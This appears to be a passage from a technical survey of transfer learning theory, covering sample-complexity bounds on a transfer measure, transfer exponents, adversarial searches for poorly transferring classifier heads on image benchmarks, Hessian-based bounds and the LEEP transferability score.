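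Zhang and colleagues bound the estimation errors with Rademacher complexity. For $m$ labelled source examples, $k$ labelled target examples and the 0-1 loss, they prove that with probability at least $1-p$, the true measure exceeds the sample measure by at most $2(B_m + B_k)$, where

$$B_n = 2\mathfrak{R}_n(\mathcal{F}_\Gamma) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(4/p)}{2n}}$$

is a bound on the estimation error from $n$ examples.

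The set $\mathcal{F}_\Gamma$ contains one function for each classifier, equal to 1 where the classifier is wrong and 0 where it is right. Its Rademacher complexity is

$$\mathfrak{R}_m(\mathcal{F}) = \frac{1}{m}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{f}\,\bigl(\sigma_1 f(w_1) + \dots + \sigma_m f(w_m)\bigr)\right]$$

where the $w_i$ are random labelled examples and each $\sigma_i$ is 1 or -1 with equal probability. The complexity measures how well the set can fit pure noise. With two labels, $2\mathfrak{R}_m(\mathcal{F}_\Gamma)$ has a simple meaning. Replace every label with a coin flip, find the classifier in $\Gamma$ that fits these labels best, and call its average error $e$. Then $2\mathfrak{R}_m(\mathcal{F}_\Gamma) = 1 - 2e$. A single fixed classifier gets half the coin flips wrong, so its complexity is zero. A class that can fit any labels has $e = 0$, so $2\mathfrak{R}_m(\mathcal{F}_\Gamma)$ is 1.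 The slack then exceeds 1, the largest value that the transfer measure can take, and the theorem says nothing.

For a finite set there is a more direct calculation. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error of one fixed classifier on $n$ examples is off by more than $t$ with probability at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. A set of 1,000 classifiers has 2,000 errors on two domains. All of them are within $t$ with 95% confidence if each one fails with probability at most 0.05/2,000. With 10,000 labelled examples per domain, this gives $t = 0.0238$, and the slack is four times that, or 0.095. (The Rademacher theorem, with a standard bound on the complexity of a finite set, gives 0.21 for the same case.)

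| Quantity estimated, with 95% confidence | Labelled source examples | Labelled target examples | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target error of one fixed classifier | none | 10,000 | 0.014 |
| Change in error of one fixed classifier | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.030 |
| Transfer measure over 1,000 classifiers | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.095 |
| Transfer measure over a million classifiers | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.121 |
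| Target error of one fixed classifier | none | 500 | 0.061 |
| Transfer measure over 1,000 classifiers | 10,000 | 500 | 0.260 |

The slack of 0.095 is seven times the slack for one classifier's target error. A factor of four comes from the four risk terms, and a factor of 1.75 comes from covering 1,000 classifiers and two domains. The second factor is small because the slack depends on the number of classifiers only through its logarithm.

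In the last row, the hospital's 500 scans limit the precision of the estimate. Even with unlimited source data, the slack would be about 0.21. The transfer measure between the clinic and the cancer centre was 0.08, which can't be distinguished from zero because the slack was 0.095. Reducing the slack to 0.01 would take about 900,000 labelled examples per domain, because the slack is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. *Transfer Learning Through Conditional Quantile Matching* (2026) notes that Rademacher complexity also shrinks at about this rate in many common settings, with constants that depend heavily on the function class.

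Infinite sets of classifiers can have uniform convergence too. A common measure of their size is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the classifiers can label in every possible way. Threshold classifiers have a VC dimension of 1, since they can give a single input either label but cannot label two inputs in all four ways. Zhang and colleagues' bound for such sets gives a slack of 0.23 for thresholds with 10,000 examples per domain.

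### What the claim leaves out

The claim is correct about the number of examples, but it assumes that labels from the target are available. Zhang and colleagues defend this by saying that they use the target data only for evaluation, not for training. A hospital considering a single detector can use its 500 labelled scans to estimate that detector's error directly, to within about six points. The transfer measure over 1,000 detectors has a slack of 26 points, so it is worth using only for someone who needs a statement about all the detectors.

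Comparing two detectors takes fewer labelled examples if they rarely disagree. If they disagree on 1% of scans, only those scans contribute to the difference between their error rates. On 10,000 scans, the estimated difference then has a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for the estimated error rate of a single detector that is wrong 10% of the time. Hanneke and Kpotufe use a similar condition, that classifiers with a small excess risk rarely disagree. Under this condition, excess risk falls like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the most favourable case. The lemma's bound does not improve when detectors rarely disagree, because it bounds each of the four risks separately.

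The lemma also treats $\Gamma$ as fixed, but the near-optimal source set depends on the unknown source distribution. Even with a short list of classifiers, one must use a sample to decide which belong to the set. In the earlier example of 1,000 detectors and 10,000 source scans, each error is known to within 2.4 points. To be sure of including every detector within one point of the best, the hospital must keep all those within about 5.8 points of the best on the sample. Some of these may truly be 10.5 points worse than the best.

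The wider set can only raise the transfer measure, so the hospital's estimate is cautious, but it may be far too pessimistic. Hanneke and Kpotufe build their methods on sets of this kind, which they call strong confidence sets. With high probability, such a set contains every classifier with very low excess risk and none with excess risk above a stated limit.

Large networks pose a more serious problem. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) points out that the VC dimension of a class of neural networks usually exceeds the number of samples. In Zhang and colleagues' bound, the slack drops below 1 only when each domain has about 200 labelled examples per unit of VC dimension. If the VC dimension of ResNet-18 equalled its 11 million weights, each domain would need more than two billion labelled examples.

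*Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz, 2023) tested existing bounds on target error in image classification. All were vacuous, meaning they guaranteed nothing useful, and much of the looseness came from the terms for sampling error. Breitholtz then combined the bounds with PAC-Bayes analysis, which bounds the average error of a classifier drawn at random from a distribution. The bound loosens as training moves that distribution further from one fixed in advance. This greatly improved the guarantees. The tightest bound that could be estimated reweights the source examples to resemble the target and assumes that the domains overlap. These results only partly answer the objection, because they bound the error of the trained classifier, whereas the transfer measure needs a bound that holds for every classifier in $\Gamma$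 at once.

Finally, "no harder" refers to the number of examples, not the amount of computation. Computing the estimate still requires finding the classifier with the largest gap. A search that misses it gives too low a value, and the slack in the lemma does not cover that error. The older divergences have the same problem. According to *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024), the discrepancy distance between two domains is generally hard to compute. The paper gives provably efficient tests for a version that compares one fixed classifier with the rest of the class. These results cover particular classes, such as constant-depth circuits, and do not establish whether efficient tests exist for deep networks.

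### What a source example is worth

The transfer measure also limits how far extra source data can lower the guarantee, because it adds a fixed amount to the source excess risk. For the clinic and the cancer centre, the measure was 0.08 over all thresholds with a source excess risk of at most 0.01. If further training at the clinic reduces a detector's excess risk to 0.001, the guarantee for the centre is still 0.081. But target excess risk in this example is never more than nine times source excess risk, so the true limit is 0.009. One could recompute the measure over only the thresholds with a source excess risk of at most 0.001, but would have to do so after every improvement.

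Hanneke and Kpotufe avoid this with the transfer exponent $\rho$. Write $\mathcal{E}$ for excess risk and $h_\mathcal{S}^*$ for the best source classifier. Then $\rho$ is a transfer exponent if, for some constant $C$ and every $h$ in the class,

$$\mathcal{E}_\mathcal{T}(h) \le C\,\mathcal{E}_\mathcal{S}(h)^{1/\rho} + \mathcal{E}_\mathcal{T}(h_\mathcal{S}^*)$$

The last term is the target excess risk that remains after a learner finds the best source classifier. It is zero if the domains share a best classifier, and more source data then reduces the target excess risk towards zero. For the clinic and the centre, $\rho$ is 1 and $C$ is 9.

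The exponent determines how many target examples the source data can replace. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) explains that when the domains share a best classifier, the lowest excess risk that any method can guarantee is of the order

$$\left(m^{1/\rho} + k\right)^{-1/(2-\beta)}$$

for $m$ source and $k$ target examples. The number $\beta$ is between 0 and 1 and is higher when the labels are less noisy. With $\rho = 1$, 10,000 source examples count as 10,000 target examples, apart from constants. With $\rho = 2$, they count as only 100, which adds little to the hospital's 500 scans. Matching those 500 would take 250,000 source examples. An exponent below 1 means that source examples are worth more than target examples, for instance because the source has more cases near the boundary between the classes.

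The exponent describes transfer more accurately than an additive gap, but it is harder to estimate because it depends on what happens as the source excess risk approaches zero, where a finite sample provides little evidence. Hanneke and Kpotufe call their more general moduli of transfer impractical to estimate. They instead look for learning methods that perform as well as they would if the relation between source and target were known.

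### Combining source and target data

Such a method should at least do as well as the better of the two datasets. Let $\epsilon_\mathcal{S}$ and $\epsilon_\mathcal{T}$ be the excess risks that a learner can reach on each domain with that domain's own data, and let $\delta(\epsilon_\mathcal{S})$ be the weak modulus, the largest target excess risk that a source excess risk of $\epsilon_\mathcal{S}$ allows. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that the best guarantee based on the weak modulus alone is of the order of

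$$\min\{\epsilon_\mathcal{T},\ \delta(\epsilon_\mathcal{S})\}$$

A hospital would get this if someone told it which dataset to ignore. The strong modulus, which also uses target labels to rule out classifiers, can give a better guarantee.

Common methods can miss even the weaker goal. One is to train a model on each dataset and keep the one that does better on held-out target data. Hanneke and Kpotufe consider a single kind of input whose label is 1 slightly more than half the time in both domains. Suppose the share is 51%. A model trained on unlimited source data correctly predicts 1. But if the hospital has 500 target labels for training and 500 for validation, the wrong label will be the majority in both sets about one time in ten. The hospital then trains a model that predicts the wrong label and chooses it over the correct source model.

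Training on the combined source and target data fails when their labels conflict. If every input has opposite labels in the source and target, and the source has more examples, the combined model is always wrong on the target, although training on the target data alone would have produced a perfect model. Fine-tuning that is restricted to classifiers that do well on the source fails in the same case, because the restriction excludes every classifier that does well on the target.

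A more careful rule keeps the source model unless it does worse on the target validation data by more than chance could explain. Hanneke and Kpotufe show that this rule achieves the better of the two guarantees but cannot combine the information in both datasets. Their own procedure combines it by making a confidence set of classifiers from each dataset and returning any classifier that belongs to both. If there is none, it picks the classifier with the lowest source error among those that do well on the target. The procedure doesn't require knowing how the domains are related, and its guarantee is never worse than that from the target data alone, apart from constants. It is computationally feasible for linear regression but mostly of theoretical interest, since nobody can list such sets for a large network.

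Hanneke and Kpotufe found essentially no gain from combining the datasets in linear regression, but *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) describes a setting in ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) where using both datasets gives a strictly faster rate than using either alone. The results are compatible because the moduli use only the relation between the two excess risks, while the ridge analysis also assumes a particular pattern in how much the inputs vary in different directions. The ridge paper also shows that a learner can reach the faster rate with only the pre-trained estimator and the target data.

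*A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) finds both patterns in the same problem, in which the inputs differ between domains but the relation between inputs and outputs does not. At some sample sizes, source and target data reinforce each other, while at others the error shrinks at essentially the same rate as with the better dataset alone. The paper's estimator achieves these rates without needing information about how the domains are related.

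### Choosing a model class without knowing the relation

All these guarantees are for one class of classifiers. The hospital must also decide how large a network to use, and the transfer exponent can differ between classes. In *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning*, Hanneke, Kpotufe and Mahdaviyeh (2023) study a sequence of classes in which each contains the one before, such as networks of increasing width. They construct two-layer networks for which the best source classifier does better on the target as the width grows, but the transfer exponent gets worse. A wide network would then be better when there is plenty of source data, and a narrow one when there is little.

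Hanneke and colleagues give a method for when the class with the best trade-off is unknown. It does as well as the smallest class containing the best source classifier, or as well as target data alone if that is better. They also prove that no method can do better in general, and that the result can be arbitrarily worse than that of the class with the best trade-off.

Their proof uses two classes with different exponents, say 1 and 2, and the learner isn't told which class has which. A learner that knew would reach a target excess risk of order $1/m$, while one that doesn't can guarantee only $1/\sqrt{m}$. With a million source examples, these are one in a million and one in a thousand, ignoring constants. The inputs that distinguish the two classes are so rare that, with probability at least 7/8, neither the source nor the target sample contains any, so the data can't reveal the better class.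 The result holds when target data is scarce, at most 176 examples in this case. It also allows for any sequence of classes, and Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether further assumptions about the classes could reduce the loss.

Choosing among a few predictors that are already trained can take fewer labelled examples. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) considers linear predictors trained on source data with different sets of features. For example, one skin cancer predictor might use only causes of the disease, while another also uses a symptom whose relationship to the disease may differ in the new population. The number of target labels needed to choose between them depends on the margin, which is the difference between their target risks.

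Kostin and colleagues prove that a margin in squared error of order $\log M / k$ is enough to choose among $M$ predictors with $k$ target labels, given enough source data and a limited shift in the inputs. With a smaller margin, no method can reliably match the better of two predictors, even with unlimited source data. Ordinary cross-validation may need a margin of order $1/\sqrt{k}$. With 500 labels and two predictors, ignoring constants, the first margin is about 0.001 and the cross-validation margin is about 0.045.

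### What more source data cannot settle

Two papers distinguish the uncertainty that more source data removes from the uncertainty that remains. *The Statistical Cost of Adaptation in Multi-Source Transfer Learning* (2026) derives the best possible rate for estimating a target parameter when the learner knows in advance how biased each source may be. With a single source, the learner chooses between using the target data alone and using both datasets. In *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, Chen and Feng (2026) examine the case where the bias is unknown and the learner trains on a weighted mixture of source and target data.

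Chen and Feng describe each domain's influence at a given input as a vote, equal to the density of inputs there multiplied by how strongly the labels favour one class. If the target's vote at some input is 0.2 and the source's is -0.3, the mixture favours the wrong class for the target once the source has more than 40% of the weight. From these votes, they compute the largest target excess risk compatible with any given excess risk on the mixture. Like the weak modulus, this curve converts one excess risk into another, but it changes with the weight the learner chooses. They measure both risks with the hinge loss, which also penalises correct predictions that are too close to the boundary.

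The curve shows that a source can both help and harm. Confident source labels make the mixture easier to learn, so a learner reaches a lower excess risk on it with the same data. But where the source and target favour opposite labels and nearly cancel out, mistakes add almost nothing to the excess risk on the mixture and may add a lot on the target. Two mixtures can give very different guarantees for the target, even if both have the same best classifier as the target and the learner does equally well on both.

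For a class of problems in which the source boundary is a tilted version of the target boundary, Chen and Feng find the best possible rate. With $m$ source and $k$ target examples, the target excess risk is of the order of

$$\left[k + \frac{s^2}{1/m + \tau^2}\right]^{-1}$$

where $s$ is the strength of the source signal in the target's direction and $\tau$ limits the tilt. The fraction is the number of target examples that the source is worth. If $s$ is 0.5 and $\tau$ is 0.05, then 10,000 source examples are worth about 96 target examples, and an unlimited number are worth 100. At that point the learner knows the source boundary exactly, but not in which direction the target boundary differs from it. Only target labels can settle that.

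In this setting, Chen and Feng's method comes within a logarithmic factor of the best rate without knowing $s$ or $\tau$. It uses target data to check whether the source helps, and falls back on the target data if the source is useless. This result differs from the one on model classes because it assumes tilted boundaries, which allow the domains to differ in far fewer ways than an arbitrary sequence of classes does.

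## Computing the gap for a neural network

Even with enough labelled scans from both hospitals, we still have to find the near-optimal detector with the largest gap. With threshold classifiers, we can compute both errors at each threshold, but a neural network has too many possible weight settings to check each one. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) explains that listing all near-optimal networks is impossible because their number depends on the number of local minima (weight settings that no small change improves), which grows exponentially with the number of weights.

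Zhang and colleagues instead search for a bad classifier by gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that raises the gap fastest. Gradient ascent doesn't work on the error rate, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every prediction on a sample the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

### Replacing the error rate with a training loss

The usual substitute is cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. If a classifier gives the true label probability $p$, the loss is $-\log_2 p$. It is 0 for $p = 1$, 1 for $p = 1/2$ and 3.3 for $p = 0.1$. When a classifier makes a mistake, some other label has at least as high a probability as the true one, so $p$ is at most 1/2 and the loss is at least 1. Cross-entropy in base 2 is therefore never lower than the 0-1 loss. (With natural logarithms the loss at $p = 1/2$ is only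 0.69, and this no longer holds.)

Let $\Gamma$ contain the classifiers whose source cross-entropy is within $\delta_S$ of the lowest, and let $\epsilon_\mathcal{T}^*$ be the lowest target cross-entropy in $\Gamma$. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the one-sided transfer measure, computed with cross-entropy, is at most $\delta$, then every $h$ in $\Gamma$ satisfies

$$\epsilon_\mathcal{T}^{0\text{-}1}(h) \le \epsilon_\mathcal{T}^* + \delta_S + \delta$$

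where the left side is the target error rate. The error rate is at most the target cross-entropy, which exceeds its lowest value by at most the source excess loss plus $\delta$.

Suppose $\delta_S$ is 0.02, $\delta$ is 0.03 and $\epsilon_\mathcal{T}^*$ is 0.30. The target error is then at most 35%. If the best classifier has 5% error, this guarantees an excess risk of at most 30 percentage points, 25 of which come from the difference between cross-entropy and error rate. The guarantee is only useful if some classifier in $\Gamma$ is correct and confident on nearly all target scans.

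A large gap in cross-entropy, however, need not mean a large gap in error. A scan whose true label gets a probability of one in a million adds about 20 to the total loss but only one mistake. Gradient ascent can therefore raise the loss by making wrong predictions more confident, without causing new mistakes. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) describe this weakness in a related search for a classifier that agrees with a given one on the source but disagrees with it on the target. They show that maximising cross-entropy can be a poor way to maximise disagreement, and propose another loss.

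That loss has a flaw too. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove that even optimising it perfectly can miss the largest difference between target and source disagreement. If the given classifier is the true labelling rule, this difference is exactly the gap in error rates that the transfer measure needs. They propose a loss without this flaw, and optimising it gave larger differences than the existing losses in almost 80% of the cases they tested.

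### Searching around the trained classifier

The near-optimal set is unknown for a neural network, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with a ball of weight settings around the trained ones. They reason that moving the weights by a distance $r$ changes the source loss by at most a constant times $r$, so weights close enough to the best ones are near-optimal too.

The constant can be very large. For cross-entropy it includes the factor $1/(p_{\min}\ln 2)$, where $p_{\min}$ is the lowest probability the classifier gives to any label. If $p_{\min}$ is 0.001, the factor is about 1,440. Even if the predicted probabilities change no faster than the weights, an allowed source loss of 0.05 gives a radius of only 0.00003. The experiments use radii from 0.1 to 3.5, so the theory does not guarantee that every classifier in the ball is near-optimal, and one has to check the source accuracy after the search.

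The search leaves the feature extractor frozen and changes only the head, which is a single linear layer in these experiments. For PACS, with 2,048 features and seven categories, the head has 14,343 weights. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start from the weights of the trained head.
2. Compute the cross-entropy on every domain, including the target, and pick the domains with the highest and the lowest loss.
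3. Change the head by gradient ascent to increase the difference between these two losses.
4. If the weights are now further than $\delta$ from the trained ones, move them straight back to the surface of the ball.
5. If the gap is the largest so far, save it along with the losses and accuracies on each domain.
6. Go back to step 2, since a different pair of domains may now have the largest gap.

Zhang and colleagues ran this three times for each model, for ten epochs each time, and reported the run with the largest accuracy gap between the target and a source domain.

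For the clinic and the cancer centre, the trained threshold is zero, and a threshold $\rho < 0$ has a gap of $0.8|\rho|$. A search with a radius of 0.1 ends at -0.1 with a gap of 0.08, which is the earlier transfer measure. A search with a radius of 1 ends at the detector that never reports a tumour, with a gap of 0.8.

The transfer measure also subtracts the lowest losses, which are unknown. Zhang and colleagues use the approximate lower bound

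$$T_\Gamma(\mathcal{S}\|\mathcal{T}) \gtrsim \max_{\|\theta-\hat\theta\| \le \delta}\left[\epsilon_\mathcal{T}(h_\theta) - \epsilon_\mathcal{S}(h_\theta)\right] - \epsilon_\mathcal{T}(h_{\hat\theta})$$

where $\hat\theta$ are the trained weights. The table lists each approximation and how it affects the estimate.

| In the definition | In the algorithm | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Cross-entropy | Either direction |
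| All near-optimal source classifiers | All heads within a radius $\delta$ | Too low if the ball excludes near-optimal classifiers, too high if it includes poor ones |
| Ball centred on the best source classifier | Ball centred on the trained classifier | Either direction |
| Lowest target loss and lowest source loss | Target loss of the trained classifier, and zero | Too low |
| Largest gap | Largest gap that gradient ascent finds | Too low |
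| True distributions | Samples | Either direction |

### Results on four image collections

Zhang and colleagues tested domain generalization methods, which train a model on several source domains to perform well on a target domain left out of training. Their datasets include RotatedMNIST, which has 70,000 handwritten digits in six domains, rotated by 0 to 75 degrees. The target is the upright digits. In PACS, the target is the art paintings. Office-Home has 15,588 pictures of everyday objects in 65 categories, and the target is again art. WILDS-FMoW has about 470,000 satellite images in 62 categories, and the target is the smallest of five world regions.

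Plain training minimises the average loss over the source domains. DANN also trains the features so that a second network cannot use them to identify an image's domain. Mixup trains on blends of images, CORAL matches the covariances of the features across domains, and spectral decoupling penalises large network outputs. (The paper's main text calls it "spectral decomposition", but the appendix uses the correct name.) The table gives accuracies in percent before and after the search. "Source" is the source domain with the lowest loss.

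| Dataset and radius | Method | Target accuracy | Source accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RotatedMNIST, 2 | Plain training | 92.9 → 78.6 | 98.8 → 97.2 |
| | DANN | 95.4 → 85.8 | 98.3 → 96.2 |
| | CORAL | 95.9 → 91.8 | 99.3 → 98.9 |
| | Spectral decoupling | 95.6 → 92.8 | 99.0 → 99.0 |
| PACS, 0.2 | Plain training | 74.3 → 63.3 | 96.1 → 94.9 |
| | Mixup | 86.1 → 66.3 | 99.7 → 96.4 |
| | CORAL | 83.1 → 80.7 | 97.3 → 97.6 |
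| | Spectral decoupling | 85.3 → 80.4 | 98.2 → 97.6 |
| Office-Home, 0.1 | Plain training | 54.4 → 47.6 | 88.2 → 87.4 |
| | Mixup | 60.6 → 53.4 | 90.8 → 90.1 |
| | CORAL | 59.8 → 56.7 | 89.1 → 88.7 |
| | Spectral decoupling | 64.3 → 63.5 | 91.5 → 92.3 |

On the rotated digits, DANN lost ten points of accuracy on the target when it lost two on the source. For Mixup on PACS, Zhang and colleagues report that target accuracy fell by more than 30% while source accuracy stayed roughly level. Their detailed figures, which stop at a radius of 0.2, show a smaller effect, with accuracy falling 20 points on the target and three on the source.

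CORAL and spectral decoupling held up better on these three datasets. Zhang and colleagues write that neither always did well on Office-Home and WILDS-FMoW, though spectral decoupling had the highest Office-Home target accuracy of the nine methods in their table, both before and after the search. Good results on one dataset did not always carry over to another. For example, MMD, which also matches features across domains, kept 93.6% target accuracy on the rotated digits but fell from 81.4% to 65.0% on PACS.

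For plain training on the rotated digits, the search at a radius of 2 found a classifier with a target loss of 0.975 and a source loss of 0.083. The trained classifier's target loss was 0.229, so the lower bound on the transfer measure is 0.975 - 0.083 - 0.229, or 0.66. For spectral decoupling at the same radius, the bound is -0.11, which gives no information. A classifier with a higher target loss can also have higher target accuracy. Spectral decoupling at a radius of 3 had a target loss of 1.07, compared with 0.98 for plain training at a radius of 2, but its target accuracy was ten points higher.

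### A counterexample but no certificate

A single classifier can be enough to disprove transferability. The one the search found for Mixup on PACS has 3.6% error on the photos, so its source excess risk is at most 3.6 points. Its error on the paintings is 19.8 points higher than the trained classifier's, so its target excess risk is at least 19.8 points. Apart from sampling error, this shows that the photos are not (0.036, 0.19)-transferable to the paintings for linear classifiers on Mixup's features. The argument uses only measured error rates, so it does not depend on the approximations in the search.

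The evidence is weaker when source accuracy also falls a lot. For RSC, another method tested on PACS, target accuracy fell from 77.8% to 43.5%, but source accuracy also fell, from 95.8% to 82.6%, so someone choosing a classifier by source accuracy would have rejected this one.

Zhang and colleagues warn that a bad classifier may exist even if the search doesn't find one. Even for a linear head, the difference between two cross-entropies can have several local maxima, and gradient ascent may stop at a low one. A bad classifier may also lie outside the ball or need different features.

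A trained model can still be good when there is a bad classifier near it. In the PACS table, Mixup had the highest accuracy on the paintings before the search. Training may also never produce one of the bad heads, so it is useful to compare models that it does produce. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* compared such models on medical images. Among equally valid ResNet-50 models for breast ultrasound, accuracy differed by up to 16%, and validation accuracy was a poor predictor of test accuracy.

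A hospital that has already chosen its detector may prefer the reverse search, which fixes the classifier and looks for the target domain where it does worst. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) searches all target domains consistent with stated assumptions about what may change, so its result depends on those assumptions being right. In one simulated example, two classifiers that did well on the source also did well on every such domain, while a third had 90% error on the worst one.

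### The radius and the scale of the weights

A radius is meaningful only relative to the scale of the weights. Suppose we halve all of a network's features and double the weights of its head, ignoring the constant terms. Every prediction stays the same, but a given change in those weights now has half the effect, so a radius of 0.2 allows only what a radius of 0.1 allowed before. For Mixup on PACS, the target accuracy after the search was 79.0% at a radius of 0.1 and 66.3% at 0.2. The same model could get either result at a nominal radius of 0.2, depending on how its weights are scaled.

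This makes it risky to compare methods at equal radius. Comparing them at an equal loss of source accuracy is fairer and can change their ranking. At a radius of 0.2 on PACS, spectral decoupling lost 4.9 points on the target, while SagNet, which trains features to ignore an image's style, lost 16.9. But SagNet also lost far more source accuracy. In the runs where each lost 2.1 points on the source, spectral decoupling lost 12.0 points on the target (at a radius of 0.3) and SagNet lost 6.1 (at 0.1). These differences are uncertain because the reported percentages correspond to a test set of 334 photos, where 2.1 points is seven photos.

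CORAL still does well in this comparison. Its performance fell 5.1 points on the target domain when it fell 0.6 points on the source domains. For the same source drop, VREx, which evens out the losses across source domains, fell 7.3 points on the target.

### Training against the search

Zhang and colleagues turn the search into a training method, called Transfer, that uses only the source domains. It looks for features $g$ and a head $h$ that solve

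$$\min_{g,h}\left[A(g,h) + \max_{h'} G(g,h')\right]$$

where $A$ is the average loss over the source domains and $G$ is the highest source loss minus the lowest. The head $h'$ is an adversarial copy of $h$ whose weights may differ from those of $h$ by a distance of at most $\delta$. At each step, the method copies the head and trains the copy by gradient ascent to increase the gap between the source domains. It then holds the copy fixed and updates the features and the real head to reduce both the average loss and the gap.

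If this objective is at most $\eta$, then on any target that is a mixture of the source domains, every head in the ball has a loss of at most $2\eta$ plus a term proportional to the radius. If the sources are photos, cartoons and sketches, a set of paintings is not such a mixture unless it looks like one in feature space, so the guarantee does not necessarily cover the targets in the experiments.

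Zhang and colleagues report that Transfer did well on all four datasets and was comparable to CORAL and spectral decoupling. Its good results under the search are partly expected, since it trains against the same kind of search. On Office-Home, it started from a model trained with spectral decoupling, which makes Transfer's own contribution hard to judge.

The method takes a lot of computation. On RotatedMNIST and PACS it took 8,000 training steps with 30 ascent steps each, or 240,000 in all, while the other methods took 5,000 training steps. An ascent step takes less computation than an ordinary one because it changes only the head. The number of ascent steps, the learning rate and the radius all need tuning. Zhang and colleagues note that the radius can be so large that the weights never reach the edge of the ball, in which case the number and size of the steps limit the search instead.

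### Bounds from curvature

Two later papers, which share authors with the original one, avoid the inner search. Hemati, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization*, use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around a point. Suppose the same head minimises the source and target losses, and both losses have a curvature of at least $\mu$ in every direction. Near the minimum, excess loss is half the curvature times the squared distance. Heads with a source excess loss of at most $\delta_S$ lie within a distance of $\sqrt{2\delta_S/\mu}$, so

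$$T_\Gamma(\mathcal{S}\|\mathcal{T}) \le \frac{\delta_S}{\mu}\,\|H_\mathcal{T} - H_\mathcal{S}\| + \text{smaller terms}$$

The published theorem omits the square root. For a model with a single weight, a source curvature of 1 and a target curvature of 9, a source excess loss of 0.01 corresponds to a target excess loss of 0.09. The bound is exactly equal to the difference, 0.08.

Unlike the search, this gives an upper bound, so it can certify transfer where its assumptions hold. The main assumption, that the same head is best for both domains, often fails. The bound also requires target labels, so in training Hemati and colleagues match the Hessians of the source domains with each other instead. When they reran the search on PACS and Office-Home, their models' target accuracy held up. Their theory also helps explain CORAL's results, because matching feature covariances approximately matches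 the Hessians. The better of their two methods reached 84.8% on PACS, compared with 83.0% for plain training and 82.6% for CORAL. On a small task with coloured digits, it took four times as long as plain training.

*Moment Alignment* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to several source domains and to cases where no head is best on all of them. The bound also depends on the gradients and on how far a compromise head falls short of the best one for each domain. Like the guarantee for Transfer, it assumes the target is a mixture of the sources.

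Chen and colleagues compute the Hessian of a linear head exactly from a formula. Their training step took 0.73 seconds on PACS, compared with 0.36 for plain training and 7.3 for the better of the two 2023 methods. Their method averaged 71.5% accuracy over five datasets, against 69.2% for plain training, but about 70% of that gain came from one dataset of coloured digits. They also chose the training settings using held-out target images, which would not be available for an unseen domain.

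## Ranking pre-trained models from labelled target data

The search for a bad classifier needs labelled data from both domains. A hospital choosing among 20 downloaded models has only the models and its own 500 labelled scans. It wants to know which models will do best after fine-tuning, and most methods for this case follow the same steps:

1. Pass the labelled scans once through a model without changing its weights.
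2. Record either the frozen features or the model's predictions, which refer to the classes it learned from the source data.
3. Compute a score for how well these outputs match the target labels.
4. Repeat this for every model, rank the models by score, and fine-tune the top few.

The methods differ mainly in the third step, which takes little time. *Transferability Estimation using Bhattacharyya Class Separability* (Pándy, Agostinelli and colleagues, 2021) timed four scores on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Once the features were available, computing the score on a single processor took 0.2 seconds for LEEP, 6.1 for the H-score, 7.8 for GBC and 12.0 for LogME.

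### LEEP: source classes as evidence

LEEP, short for log expected empirical prediction, measures how much information a pre-trained model's predictions carry about the target labels, even if the model was trained on different classes. For example, a network trained on everyday photographs has no class for tumours, but if it labels most tumour scans "jellyfish" and most healthy scans "balloon", its predictions still help predict the diagnosis.

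Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, start from the probability $\theta(x)_z$ that the model gives to source class $z$ for input $x$. They use the $n$ target examples to estimate how often each target label $y$ goes with each source class:

$$\hat P(y,z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,y_i=y}\theta(x_i)_z, \qquad \hat P(y|z) = \frac{\hat P(y,z)}{\sum_{y'}\hat P(y',z)}$$

Together with the model's predictions, these estimates form a simple classifier for the target labels. LEEP is the average logarithm of the probability that this classifier gives to the correct label:

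$$\mathrm{LEEP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(\sum_z \hat P(y_i|z)\,\theta(x_i)_z\right)$$

Suppose a model with two source classes is run on images of two cats and two dogs. Source class 1 receives a total probability of 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 from the cats and 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 from the dogs, so an image in this class is a cat with probability 1.7/2.1, or 0.81. Source class 2 receives 0.3 from the cats and 1.6 from the dogs, so an image in it is a dog with probability 1.6/1.9, or 0.84, and a cat with probability 0.16. For the first cat, the simple classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.16, or 0.74.

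| Image | Source prediction | Probability of the correct label | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cat | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.744 | -0.295 |
| Second cat | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.679 | -0.387 |
| First dog | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.647 | -0.436 |
| Second dog | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.777 | -0.252 |

The average of the last column is -0.34, and the best possible score is 0. If the model made the same prediction for every image, the simple classifier could only use the label frequencies, and the score would be log 0.5, or -0.69.

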